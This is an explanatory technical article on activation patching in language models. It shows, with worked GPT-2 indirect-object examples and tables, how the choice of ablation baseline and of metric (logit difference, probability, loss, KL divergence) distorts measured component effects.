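# How the metric and the ablation baseline jointly determine a measured patching effect

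## How the effect of an ablation is measured

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour, and ablation is one of its main tools. A researcher runs a language model on a prompt, replaces the output of one internal component with another value, lets the rest of the computation continue, and compares the final prediction with the unmodified model's. If the prediction changes a lot, the component probably mattered. The technique has many names, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation among them. "Activation patching" is the usual term when the new value comes from another run of the same model.

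The researcher has to choose the value that replaces the ablated activation and the metric computed on the model's output. Neither choice has an obvious default, and the size of the measured effect depends on both.

### From a component's output to a probability

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which initially encodes the token and its position. Every component reads this vector and adds its output to it. Attention heads move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model studied in much of this literature, has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each.

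After the last layer the model normalizes the residual stream to a standard size and multiplies it by a matrix, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. If r is the final vector and u(Mary) is the part of the matrix that belongs to the token "Mary", then

z(Mary) = u(Mary) · norm(r)

and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(Mary) = exp z(Mary) / Σⱼ exp z(j)

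where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Since r is the sum of what the components added, each logit is also a sum of their contributions, though only approximately because of the normalization. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda describes the normalization as almost linear. In his account, a small vector orthogonal to the rest of the stream passes through as if the scale were fixed, while removing a large one rescales everything else. The softmax is much less linear because it is exponential in the logits. It also depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

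### A sentence with two names

The standard test case is indirect object identification, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues used to study GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the prompt as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", with "Mary" as the expected next token. John, the repeated name, is the subject, and Mary, who appears once, is the indirect object.

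Over 100,000 prompts of this kind, Wang and colleagues found that the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, and was higher 99.3% of the time. But the right name's average probability was 49%, and most of the remainder must have gone to tokens other than the two names. So even before any ablation, the model looks close to perfect when measured by how often it favors the right name over the wrong one, and middling when measured by the right name's probability.

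When the replacement activations come from another prompt, the closest match changes the second John to Mary: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The answer is now John. The names, their order and the grammar stay the same, and the model still has to find an indirect object. Nanda prefers pairs like this because many other mechanisms process the same sentence (recognizing English, predicting a name, favouring names already in the text), and they should behave nearly the same on both prompts.

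An altered prompt that matches the original less closely uses three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name occurs twice and there is no single right answer, so this version disturbs more of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda list several possible alterations. Swapping the roles of the two names traces the value and position of the indirect object, while removing the repetition also reveals whatever detects that a name is duplicated. Running the model on the original (clean) prompt gives the clean run, and running it on the altered (corrupted) prompt gives the corrupted run.

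### The value that goes in

Let h(x) be the vector that a component adds to the residual stream on prompt x. An ablation replaces h(x) with another vector a, so the residual stream changes by a − h(x) at that point. The choice of a is the ablation baseline, and four choices are common.

Zero ablation sets every entry of a to zero. This removes everything the component writes, including any part that is the same on every prompt. Wang and colleagues decided against it because zero is an arbitrary value, later components may rely on the average activation as a built-in constant, and the results were noisy in practice.

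Mean ablation sets a to the average of h over a stated set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant. In GPT-2 small, the "name mover" heads copy the unrepeated name to the output. After mean ablation, such a head can still signal that a name should come next, but it no longer favours Mary. The choice of prompts matters a good deal. Some name always occurs twice in the indirect-object prompts, so averaging over them would preserve the signal that a name is duplicated, which is half the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over the unrelated-names prompts. They did this separately for each sentence template because a position that holds a verb in one template may hold a noun in another.

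Resample ablation takes a from the component's activation on another prompt, drawn from a stated distribution. Averaged over many draws, the inserted vector is the mean activation, so this method too removes the information that varies between prompts. A single draw also adds information specific to the other prompt, so a name mover might now promote "Gary". The inserted vector is one that the component actually produces, which an average need not be. However, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that an activation can be natural in its source prompt and still disrupt the computation that receives it. They use three donor prompts for every prompt they test and average the results.

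Counterfactual ablation is resample ablation with a matched prompt that has a different correct answer. Whatever the component does the same way on both prompts cancels in the difference h(x′) − h(x), leaving only the fact chosen to differ. The ablation replaces this fact with its opposite rather than removing it, so a name mover that promoted Mary now promotes John. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) groups zero, mean and resample ablation together as "total ablation" and treats counterfactual ablation separately. The division makes sense because the grouped methods insert a value unrelated to the original prompt, while counterfactual ablation takes its value from a prompt built to match it.

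*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives a toy case in which resample ablation and zero ablation lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model needs a connection. The model is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that outputs at each position the share of preceding characters that are the letter x. One connection runs from the input to an attention head, and the model uses only the token positions it carries. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation leaves this information intact and the output unchanged, and the measured effect is zero on any metric. Zero ablation destroys the information, which shows that the model needs the connection. According to Miller and colleagues, whether the connection belongs to the mechanism depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task, which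 the choice of ablation partly determines.

### Direction, circuits and faithfulness

Activations can be patched in either direction between a clean run and a corrupted run. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run and checks what behavior is lost, which tests whether a component is necessary. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run and checks what behavior is restored, which tests whether the component is sufficient. Zero and mean ablation resemble noising in that they also start from the clean run.

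Noising and denoising are not symmetric, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted. If either one is enough for C, noising A has no effect while B is intact, and denoising A restores the behaviour completely.

GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do something else took over the copying. A small effect therefore shows that the model performs nearly as well without a component, even though the component may have contributed much more in the clean run.

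Researchers also ablate many components together. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a task. Faithfulness is how well that subset reproduces the full model's output when everything outside it is ablated. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads at particular token positions, about 1.1% of all head-and-position pairs. With the other heads mean-ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's average logit difference, coming within 0.46 of the original 3.56.

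That 87% depends on a particular ablation and a particular metric. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the same word, faithfulness, for the KL divergence between the full model's output distribution and the circuit's. Geng and colleagues use the negative of that quantity, so that higher is better and the intact model gets the best possible score, zero. They compute it under resample, mean and zero ablation. They also stress that the components inside the circuit still compute their outputs during the ablation, from inputs that it has altered.

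### The number read off at the end

Four measures cover most of the literature. For the running example they are:

- Logit difference: z(Mary) − z(John).
- Correct-token probability: p(Mary).
- Loss: −log p(Mary), averaged over all the predictions in the test set.
- KL divergence: Σⱼ P_clean(j) · log [P_clean(j) / P_ablated(j)], summed over the vocabulary.

The logit difference is also a difference of log-probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

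log p(Mary) = z(Mary) − log Σⱼ exp z(j)

and the same long sum appears in the expression for John. Subtract one from the other and it drops out:

log p(Mary) − log p(John) = z(Mary) − z(John)

A logit difference of 3.56 therefore means that the model assigns Mary about 35 times the probability it assigns to John, regardless of the probabilities of other tokens. A single logit cannot be interpreted this way because its zero point is arbitrary.

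Anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out of the logit difference, but a standing preference for one name remains. Nanda notes that a fixed term in GPT-2 small favours John over Mary by about 1, against a total difference of about 3 on his prompts. He recommends averaging the logit difference over each prompt and a partner prompt whose right answer is the other name, so that the preference cancels. For tasks with several right answers, such as completing a year with any later year, Geng and colleagues subtract the average logit of the wrong answers from the average logit of the right ones. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses the logit difference for tasks with single-token answers and a difference of probabilities for other tasks.

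KL divergence is not symmetric, so a report should state its direction. The usual order, also used in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), puts the clean run first. Each token's term is then weighted by its probability in the clean run, so a token that is likely in the clean run but very unlikely in the ablated run adds a great deal to the divergence. If that token's ablated probability is exactly zero, the divergence is infinite. In theory, softmax never produces an exact zero, but computer arithmetic rounds very small numbers to zero, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports infinite values for Pythia-160M for this reason.

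Rounding also distorts tiny divergences. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) scores the connections of GPT-2 small one at a time on the indirect-object task. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 1,449 of 32,477 scores came out negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be, but the ranking of the connections barely changed. In one 16-bit format, the rank correlation with the accurate scores fell to 0.74.

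The measures can give very different results for the same change. Suppose a prompt exactly matches Wang and colleagues' averages, with Mary at 49% and a logit difference of 3.56, which puts John at about 1.4%. One hypothetical ablation lowers Mary's logit by 2 and another raises John's by 2, each leaving all other logits unchanged.

| Measure | Clean run | Mary's logit lowered by 2 | John's logit raised by 2 |
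|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.56 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Probability of Mary | 49% | 11.5% | 45.0% |
| Loss (natural log) | 0.71 | 2.16 | 0.80 |
| KL divergence from clean run | 0 | 0.43 | 0.06 |

The two ablations do equal damage when measured by logit difference, but lowering Mary's logit does more than nine times as much damage as raising John's when measured by probability. Every row is correct, but the metrics make different comparisons. The logit difference compares Mary only with John, while the probability and the loss compare Mary with the whole vocabulary, where John had little probability to begin with. An ablation that removes support for Mary and one that adds support for John can therefore look similar or very different, depending on which metric the researcher chooses.

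### Two things called a baseline

The word "baseline" is confusing here because it can mean either the ablation baseline, which is the vector inserted into the model, or the score that corresponds to zero on a normalized metric. Many papers report a recovered fraction, in which 1 stands for the clean run and 0 for some damaged reference run. The choice of that reference run is separate from the choice of which vector to insert.

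In an example from Nanda, the logit difference is x on the clean prompt of the matched pair and −x on the corrupted one. If all the logits are set to zero, the output is uniform over the vocabulary and the logit difference is zero, halfway between −x and x. This useless model has therefore "recovered" 50% of the performance on a scale that runs from the corrupted run to the clean run. It scores 0% on the circuit percentage that Wang and colleagues report, which divides the ablated logit difference by the full model's and is therefore zero when the two names have equal logits.

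Even with the reference score settled, the effects of different ablations can be hard to compare. Suppose a researcher zero-ablates a head, then ablates it again with the counterfactual activation, and gets a larger drop the second time. Call the clean logits z, the shifts that the two ablations cause d₁ and d₂, and the metric m. The measured drops are m(z) − m(z + d₁) and m(z) − m(z + d₂). If m is linear in the logits, as the logit difference is, then a drop twice as large means a shift twice as large in the direction that m measures. Probability, loss and KL divergence are not linear in the logits. They are steep in some regions and nearly flat in others, and zeros, averages and counterfactual activations tend to move the logits to different regions. Part of the gap between the two drops may then come from the shape of the metric, and it is unclear whether the two ablations can be compared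 at all.

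## Why curved metrics distort comparisons between ablations

The shape of each metric is easiest to see in a model with only two possible next tokens, Mary and John. Let d be the logit difference z(Mary) − z(John). The softmax then gives Mary the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

and the loss is the negative logarithm of that:

L = −ln p = ln(1 + e^(−d))

Both depend on d alone. If two ablations look alike on one metric and very different on another, the curves are responsible.

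### The slopes

Differentiating p with respect to d gives

slope of p = e^(−d) / (1 + e^(−d))² = p(1 − p)

and the chain rule then gives the slope of the loss:

slope of L = −(1/p) · p(1 − p) = −(1 − p)

The slope of the probability peaks at 0.25 when d = 0 and the probability is 0.5. The probability saturates at both ends. At d = 6 and d = −6 the slope is about 0.0025, so a change of one logit moves the probability by only a fraction of a percentage point.

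Loss saturates only when the model is confidently right. In that case 1 − p is close to zero, and the loss hardly changes with d. When the model is confidently wrong, 1 − p is close to 1, and the loss is almost linear in d, with each further logit lost adding nearly one unit.

Part of this carries over to a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. The University of Edinburgh's *softmax regression* notes show that the log-probability of the right token has slope 1 − p with respect to its own logit, where p is its probability, and slope −p(k) with respect to the logit of any other token k. This is why raising the logit of "John" by 2 in the earlier example changed the loss so little. "John" started with about 1.4% of the probability, so the slope of the loss with respect to its logit was initially only about 0.014.

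KL divergence has a curve of its own. With two tokens it works out as the rise in loss minus a correction:

KL(clean ‖ ablated) = (L_ablated − L_clean) − (1 − p_clean) · (d_clean − d_ablated)

For small shifts the two parts nearly cancel, leaving about ½ · p(1 − p) · δ², where δ is the change in d. Halving a small shift therefore cuts the divergence to a quarter, but only roughly halves the changes in probability and loss. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* describes the same squared relationship for nearby distributions in general. In its ablations of single connections on the indirect-object task, the median score was about 9 × 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2 small and 3 × 10⁻⁸ in GPT-2 medium. Because of the rounding problem described earlier, 32-bit arithmetic gave 19% of the connections in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one a score that was negative or off by more than 10%.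 The errors were mostly below 10⁻⁶, so they mainly affect which weak connections pass a cutoff.

### Three ablations on four metrics

Suppose the clean run has d = 6, and a researcher ablates the same component in three ways. Mean ablation lowers d to 4, zero ablation to 0, and counterfactual ablation to −4. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because the mean activation keeps some support for Mary, zero ablation leaves the two names equally likely, and the counterfactual activation supports John.

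| Ablation | d afterwards | Drop in logit difference | Drop in probability | Rise in loss | KL(clean ‖ ablated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0157 | 0.0107 |
| Zero | 0 | 6 | 0.498 | 0.691 | 0.676 |
| Counterfactual | −4 | 10 | 0.980 | 4.016 | 3.991 |
| Ratio of effects | | 1 : 3 : 5 | 1 : 32 : 63 | 1 : 44 : 256 | 1 : 63 : 372 |

Mean ablation removes a fifth as much logit difference as counterfactual ablation. Its effect looks negligible on the other three metrics because it falls entirely in the region where the model is confidently right and the curves are flat. Going from mean to zero ablation removes 4 more logits, as does going from zero to counterfactual. Each step lowers the probability by 0.482, since the curve is symmetric around d = 0, but the second raises the loss about five times as much as the first. The ratios between ablations are even larger in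 KL than in loss because the correction term subtracts almost a third of the smallest effect and less than 1% of the largest.

Counterfactual ablation may raise the loss 256 times as much as mean ablation does, but this doesn't mean that the counterfactual activation disturbed the computation 256 times as much.

The choice of baseline can also change how two components compare. Suppose the clean d is again 6, and mean-ablating one head lowers it by 1 while mean-ablating another head in the same model lowers it by 2. Counterfactual ablation quadruples these drops to 4 and 8. Measured in logit difference, the second head has twice the effect of the first under either baseline. Measured in loss, it has 3.7 times the effect under mean ablation and 17 times under counterfactual ablation. The ratio grows only because the larger drops in d reach further along the same loss curve, but a reader who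 saw only the losses might conclude that counterfactual ablation had revealed something particular to the second head.

### When the order changes too

On a single prompt with two tokens, logit difference (d), probability and loss always rank two ablations in the same order of harm, because probability rises with d and loss falls as d rises. KL divergence gives the same order if both ablations lower d from its clean value. But it also grows when an ablation raises d above that value, even though the other three metrics improve.

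The agreement no longer holds once the researcher averages over prompts, as nearly everyone does. Suppose every prompt has a clean d of 6, and mean ablation lowers it to 3 on all of them. Resample ablation leaves d unchanged on four prompts in five, and on the fifth it inserts an activation that lowers d by 10, to −4.

| Average effect | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in logit difference | 3 | 2 |
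| Drop in probability | 0.045 | 0.196 |
| Rise in loss | 0.046 | 0.80 |

Mean ablation does more damage than resample ablation when measured by logit difference. But resample ablation does more than four times as much damage as mean ablation when measured by probability, and about seventeen times as much when measured by loss. The ranking changes because probability and loss are curved functions of the logit difference d, so their averages depend on how d varies across prompts as well as on its average. After resample ablation, the average d is 4. A model with d = 4 on every prompt would give Mary a probability of 0.982, but the actual average probability is 0.802 because d has collapsed on one prompt in five.

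The example is invented, but the two baselines tend to differ in this way. A mean is the same vector each time (at least within one template), while a resampled activation depends on which donor prompt the researcher drew. If two ablations reduce the logit difference by the same amount on average but one varies more, a metric that is flat near the clean run and steep further down will show a larger average drop for the more variable one. Reporting the spread of the logit differences along with their average would show whether this is happening.

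Probability and loss can also rank ablations differently. For example, one ablation might take d from 6 to 0 on half the prompts, while another takes it from 6 to −10 on one prompt in ten. The first lowers the average probability by 0.249 and the second by only 0.100, but the first raises the average loss by 0.35 and the second by 1.00. This happens because probability can barely fall further once d reaches about −4, whereas loss keeps growing by about one unit for each logit that d drops.

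With more than two tokens, the two metrics can rank changes in opposite orders even on a single prompt. In the earlier prompt, Mary has 49% of the probability and John about 1.4%. Lowering Mary's logit by 1.5 reduces the logit difference by 1.5 and leaves Mary at about 18%. Raising John's logit by 2 reduces the logit difference by 2 and leaves Mary at 45%. The second change is larger when measured by logit difference but much smaller when measured by Mary's probability. This reversal happens because the logit difference leaves out the other tokens, not because of the curve.

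### The Eiffel Tower plot

Heimersheim and Nanda show several of these effects by plotting different metrics, layer by layer, for the same patches in GPT-2 medium on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15, as its logit passes those of the last few tokens above it. Its probability jumps around layer 17 and is flat after layer 18, although the logit difference rises only modestly around layer 17. The log-probability (the negative of the loss) levels off after layer 17. Someone with only the rank curve would look for the decisive step about two layers earlier than someone with only the probability curve.

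In their explanation, the log-probability stops rising meaningfully once the right answer is the model's top guess. The slopes suggest that it levels off slightly later. In the two-token case, the right answer becomes the top guess at d = 0, where the loss still has half its maximum slope. The loss flattens only when the right answer has most of the probability. Their own plot fits this later point better, since the right answer reaches the top rank around layer 15 and its log-probability levels off about two layers later. The plot covers one prompt in one model, so it shows how the curves can behave but not how often they mislead anyone in practice.

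"How to use and interpret activation patching" points out that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. The two-token formula gives similar numbers, with d as the logit difference. Adding 2 raises the probability by about 1 point from d = 4.5 and by 38 points from d = 0. The largest possible increase is 46 points, when d goes from −1 to 1. The starting point depends on the prompt and on whatever else the researcher has patched. In a corrupted run, the starting probability is often near zero, so it can't fall much further.

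### Accuracy and rank

Accuracy is the extreme case of the same problem. It is 1 if the right token has the highest logit and 0 otherwise, so with two tokens its curve is a step at d = 0 and flat everywhere else. Geng and colleagues note that a small change near this boundary can flip an answer, while a larger change elsewhere may leave it unchanged.

In the averaging example, mean ablation removes half of the logit difference on every prompt, but accuracy stays at 100%. Resample ablation removes less on average but lowers accuracy to 80%. Rank, the position of the correct token in the model's ordering, has more steps than accuracy but is still flat between steps.

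Step metrics such as accuracy cause particular trouble when many components each contribute a little, which Heimersheim and Nanda say is usually the case. Suppose that d is 6 and six components contribute 1 each. Removing any one of them, or even any five, leaves d at 1 or more, so accuracy doesn't change. But if another patch has already reduced d to 0.5, removing any one of the six flips the answer, and each one appears essential to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer continuous metrics for exploring a model. They find accuracy more useful for the final check of a proposed circuit, where the question may simply be whether the circuit gets the answer right.

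### Are logits the natural unit?

The argument so far treats the logit difference as the undistorted measure and the other metrics as curved functions of it. That choice needs a defence, since one could just as well start from probability and call the logit difference curved.

Heimersheim and Nanda defend logit difference on the grounds that components' contributions to the logits add up, at least approximately. For example, a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name changes the logit difference, d, by exactly 1 on the prompt about John and Mary, whatever the other components do. Its effect on the probability depends on all the other components. A component can easily add 1 to d, but it cannot easily multiply d by 1.5 or add 0.20 to a probability.

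A statistical argument in Vaintrob's *Logits, log odds and loss for parallel circuits* also supports adding logits. If two well-calibrated forecasters have independent information, the best way to combine their forecasts is to multiply the odds, which is the same as adding the log-odds. For two tokens, the log-odds are d. So if a network has several independent circuits for the same question, adding their logits is the right way to pool the evidence.

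He imagines circuits that each give odds of about 100 to 1. Two of them together have a loss of about 0.0001, and three have a loss of about 0.000001. Suppose the three are ablated one after another, and each ablation removes all of one circuit's evidence. Each ablation lowers the logit difference by 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. But the first raises the loss by about 0.0001, the second by about 0.01 and the third by about 0.68. Measured by loss, the last circuit removed looks several thousand times as important as the first, even though the circuits are identical.

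Vaintrob says that the independence picture is "not a theorem" and that it fails as soon as the model becomes at all complicated. Whether it holds in real networks has to be tested empirically. Most interventions happen well before the final layer, so the inserted vector passes through many nonlinear steps before it reaches the logits.

Some evidence comes from steering, in which researchers add a multiple of a chosen vector to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements typical of a given personality, such as a narcissistic one. As they varied the size of the added vector, the probability of the answer that matched the personality followed an S-shaped curve, so the log-odds changed roughly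 linearly, but only over a moderate range of sizes. Steering worked in only one or a few layers, and had no clear effect in some other models, including phi-4-mini-instruct. An ablation also adds a vector to the stream, a − h(x), so the result is encouraging for measuring ablation effects in logits. But researchers don't choose that vector for its smooth effect on one behaviour, and a zero or counterfactual baseline may well move the activation beyond the range in which the log-odds changed roughly linearly.

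Using a difference of logits as the unit, rather than a single logit, matters, as *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows with image classifiers. The experiment altered a network so that every logit shifted by the same amount. This left the output probabilities unchanged, but heatmaps of which pixels had mattered, computed from single logits, were badly distorted.

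*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), an earlier paper on image and DNA classifiers, also recommends measuring contributions to the logit, because a saturating output makes scores hard to compare across inputs. It also describes a kind of saturation that using logits does not prevent. In its toy network, the output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. With both inputs at 1, setting either one to zero changes nothing. This saturation happens inside the network, so the logits do not change either, and the ablation shows no effect on any metric. A metric that is linear in the logits avoids curvature only in the last step of the computation. An ablation can still have nonlinear effects earlier, for instance when a later component responds to the logit difference itself.

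The opposing view is that the probabilities are the real output. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), which is also about image classifiers, treats logits as an intermediate step toward probabilities and notes that the usual training loss applies a softmax first. It argues that gradients of the probability best capture an input's effect on a class. In its preliminary tests, gradients of the log-probability gave mostly similar heatmaps. This is expected, because on a single input the two gradients differ only by the factor 1/p. The similarity is little evidence about comparisons between ablations that end up at different values of p.

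This view seems right for some questions, because users see the model's answers and not its logits. If the model samples at the standard temperature, p is how often the user gets the right answer, and if it always picks the most likely token, accuracy measures this instead. In the table of three ablations, mean ablation removed a third of the logit difference and raised the error rate from 0.25% to 1.8%. Someone deciding whether the ablated model is still good enough to use should care about the 1.8%, and perhaps about the sevenfold increase in errors. The two logits are a better starting point for working out how much the component contributes, or whether mean ablation removed less of it than zero ablation did.

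## Logit difference when an ablation reverses, removes or breaks the answer

Logit difference avoids the nonlinearity of the softmax, but the size of the drop still depends on what the researcher inserts. Suppose that on the prompt about Mary and John, where Mary is the answer, a name mover in GPT-2 small adds 2 to the logit of every name because a name should come next. It also adds another 1 to Mary's logit and subtracts 1 from John's. It therefore adds 3 to Mary's logit and 1 to John's, which contributes 2 to the logit difference. On the matched prompt, where John is the answer, the head adds 1 to Mary's logit and 3 to John's. Over a balanced set of prompts, in which each name is the answer equally often, it adds 2 to each on average.

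The table below applies three baselines to this invented head, starting from Wang and colleagues' averages. It assumes that other names have negligible probability and that no other component responds to the ablation.

| Ablation | Head adds to Mary | Head adds to John | Logit difference | Probability of Mary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 3.56 | 49% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 3 | −0.44 | 10.0% |
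| Mean | 2 | 2 | 1.56 | 25.2% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1.56 | 4.6% |

Counterfactual ablation changes the head's contribution from +2 to −2, which lowers the logit difference by 4. Mean ablation only takes the contribution to zero, which lowers the logit difference by 2. The head is equally important in both cases, so a drop of 4 under counterfactual ablation is comparable to a drop of 2 under mean ablation, at least for a head whose contribution flips exactly.

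The same reasoning applies to larger groups of components. Replacing every activation with its counterfactual value would turn the clean run into the corrupted run, with a logit difference near −3.56. Replacing every activation with its mean over a balanced set of prompts would remove the information about which name is right, so the difference should be close to zero. If the set is unbalanced, the mean still contains some of that information. For example, if Mary is the answer on 70% of the prompts, the head's average contribution is 0.7 · 2 − 0.3 · 2 = 0.8, and mean ablation lowers the difference by 1.2 instead of 2.

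Zero ablation agrees with mean ablation in the table only because the head doesn't favour either name by a constant amount. If it also favoured John by 0.5 on every prompt, mean ablation would keep that 0.5 and still lower the difference by 2, but zero ablation would remove it and lower the difference by 1.5. Zeroing the whole residual stream would leave only the model's fixed terms. Nanda estimates that these favour John by about 1, so the logit difference would be about −1 when Mary is the answer and +1 when John is, and neither value would reflect the model's ability to find the indirect object.

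These figures follow from the symmetry of the task. In a real model, later components respond to the inserted vector, so the logit difference may take a different value.

### Support that both names share

Mean and zero ablation have the same effect on the logit difference in the table, but they leave Mary with very different probabilities. Zero ablation also removes the 2 logits that the head gave to every name, and this loss cancels when the metric subtracts John's logit from Mary's. Zero ablation is therefore the most damaging of the three when measured by probability, but does only half as much damage as counterfactual ablation when measured by logit difference. Counterfactual ablation is the only one that reverses the model's preference.

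Heimersheim and Nanda count this cancellation as an advantage because it separates the circuit that picks the right name from the one that predicts a name at all. But counterfactual and mean ablation already largely separate the two, since both keep the shared support. The cancellation matters most when the replacement removes that support, as zeros do and an activation resampled from unrelated text probably would. Under counterfactual ablation, both logit difference and Mary's probability may show little of the name-predicting circuit.

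### A flattened output that looks half recovered

Because the logit difference subtracts John's logit from Mary's, it rises by the same amount whether Mary's logit rises or John's falls. This is most misleading in denoising, because the corrupted run already favours John.

Suppose the logit difference is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, where John has a probability of 50% and Mary 0.9%. Now suppose a patch damages the model so badly that its output becomes uniform over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's. The logit difference is then 0, as in Nanda's example of a model with all its logits at zero, and this is scored as 50% recovered on a scale from −4 to +4.

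Two less destructive patches give the same score:

| Patch into the corrupted run | Logit difference | Probability of Mary | Change in log-probability of Mary | Change in log-probability of John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatten the whole output | 0 | 0.002% | −6.1 | −10.1 |
| Lower John's logit by 4 | 0 | 1.8% | +0.7 | −3.3 |
| Raise Mary's logit by 4 | 0 | 33.5% | +3.6 | −0.4 |

All three patches recover 50% by logit difference. Measured by Mary's probability, rescaled in the same way, recovery is −2% for the flattening patch, 2% for the patch that lowers John's logit and 66% for the patch that raises Mary's. The first figure is negative because the flattening patch made the right answer less likely than it was in the corrupted run.

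As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, a corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so indiscriminate damage hurts the wrong answer more than the right one. Even partial damage can therefore register as recovery. For example, a patch that halves every logit moves the difference from −4 to −2, which counts as 25% recovered.

The apparent recovery disappears if the lower endpoint is a mean-ablated run with a logit difference near 0, because the flattened output then scores 0% on a scale from 0 to 4. The score is still ambiguous, however, because if Mary and John have equal logits in the mean-ablated run, a patch that lowers John's logit by 4 scores 100%, although it may barely change Mary's probability.

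In noising, the same damage makes a component look important. Flattening the clean run's output lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0, which is half of the way to the corrupted run's −4. If the endpoint is instead a mean-ablated run with a logit difference of 0, the same drop covers the full distance. Nanda therefore advises asking whether performance fell because the patch isolated the right circuit or because it pushed the model outside its normal range.

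Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logit or log-probability of each answer separately. In the table, the flattening patch lowers both log-probabilities, so it clearly does not recover Mary. The other two patches differ in which name accounts for most of the change.

Log-probabilities alone do not always show that a patch has broken the model. Heimersheim and Nanda list them among the metrics that avoid false positives in this case, but Nanda's earlier post contains a counterexample. Suppose a model gives Rome a logit of 100 and every other token 0. Lowering Rome's logit to 0 raises the log-probability of Paris from −100 to about −10.8, although Paris's own logit has not changed. The two accounts are consistent because the effect depends on the token's starting probability. Making the distribution uniform raises the log-probability of any token that started below the uniform level,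 here 1 in 50,000, and lowers that of any token that started above it. Mary started at 0.9%, well above that level, while Paris started far below it.

In the Rome example, examining the logits separately would show that only Rome's had moved. Nanda suggests comparing Paris with another city, such as Berlin, whose logit should not increase under a patch that retrieves the right city. Subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary from each logit gives them a common reference point.

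### Changing the length of the residual stream

The final normalization makes logit difference only roughly linear in what the components write. Leaving aside fixed terms, and taking r as the final residual vector after subtracting the average of its entries,

d = k · (u(Mary) − u(John)) · r / |r|

where |r| is the length of r and k is a constant. A component can therefore change d by writing along the direction that separates the two names or by changing the length of the whole vector.

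Suppose r has length 10 and d is 4. One component has written a vector of length 6 that is orthogonal both to the rest of the stream and to the direction separating Mary from John, so it contributes nothing directly to d. Zeroing it shortens r to √(10² − 6²) = 8. The model now divides by 8 instead of 10, which raises d by 25% to 5. The component therefore appears to have been suppressing the right answer.

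The effect depends on the length of the replacement. Another orthogonal vector of length 3 gives r a length of √(8² + 3²) ≈ 8.5, and d rises by about 17%. A new vector of length 6 returns r to length 10, so d does not change. Zeros shorten r the most in this example. A mean activation's length is typically between zero and the original length because the averaged vectors partly cancel, while a resampled activation tends to be about as long as the original.

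In a corrupted run, the same rescaling works against Mary, so zeroing the component would move d from −4 to −5. A patch that adds an orthogonal vector of length 7.5 lengthens the stream to 12.5 and moves d from −4 to −3.2. On the scale from −4 to +4, this looks like a 10% recovery, a milder version of the false positive from flattening. Both shifts occur because taking the difference cancels a constant added to both logits but not a factor that multiplies them.

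Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive a formula that separates the two effects for the logit of the correct token when the ablated head is in the last layer and no other component can react. Applied to each name and subtracted, it gives

Δd = (S/S′ − 1) · d + (S/S′) · Δc

Here S and S′ are the normalization factors before and after the ablation, proportional to the length of the stream, and Δc is the change in the head's direct contribution, measured at the original scale. Suppose that a head contributes 1 to a logit difference of 4, and that zeroing it shortens the stream from 10 to 8. Then S/S′ is 1.25, and

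Δd = 0.25 · 4 − 1.25 · 1 = −0.25

The head supplies a quarter of the logit difference, but zeroing it lowers the logit difference by only about 6%. If zeroing another head caused the same shortening, the logit difference would increase whenever that head contributed less than 0.8.

Printing the separate logits also helps distinguish rescaling from new support for Mary. If Mary and John start 14 and 10 logits above the average token, a scale ratio of 1.25 raises them to 17.5 and 12.5. The equal proportional rise suggests rescaling.

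### How large the rescaling is in real models

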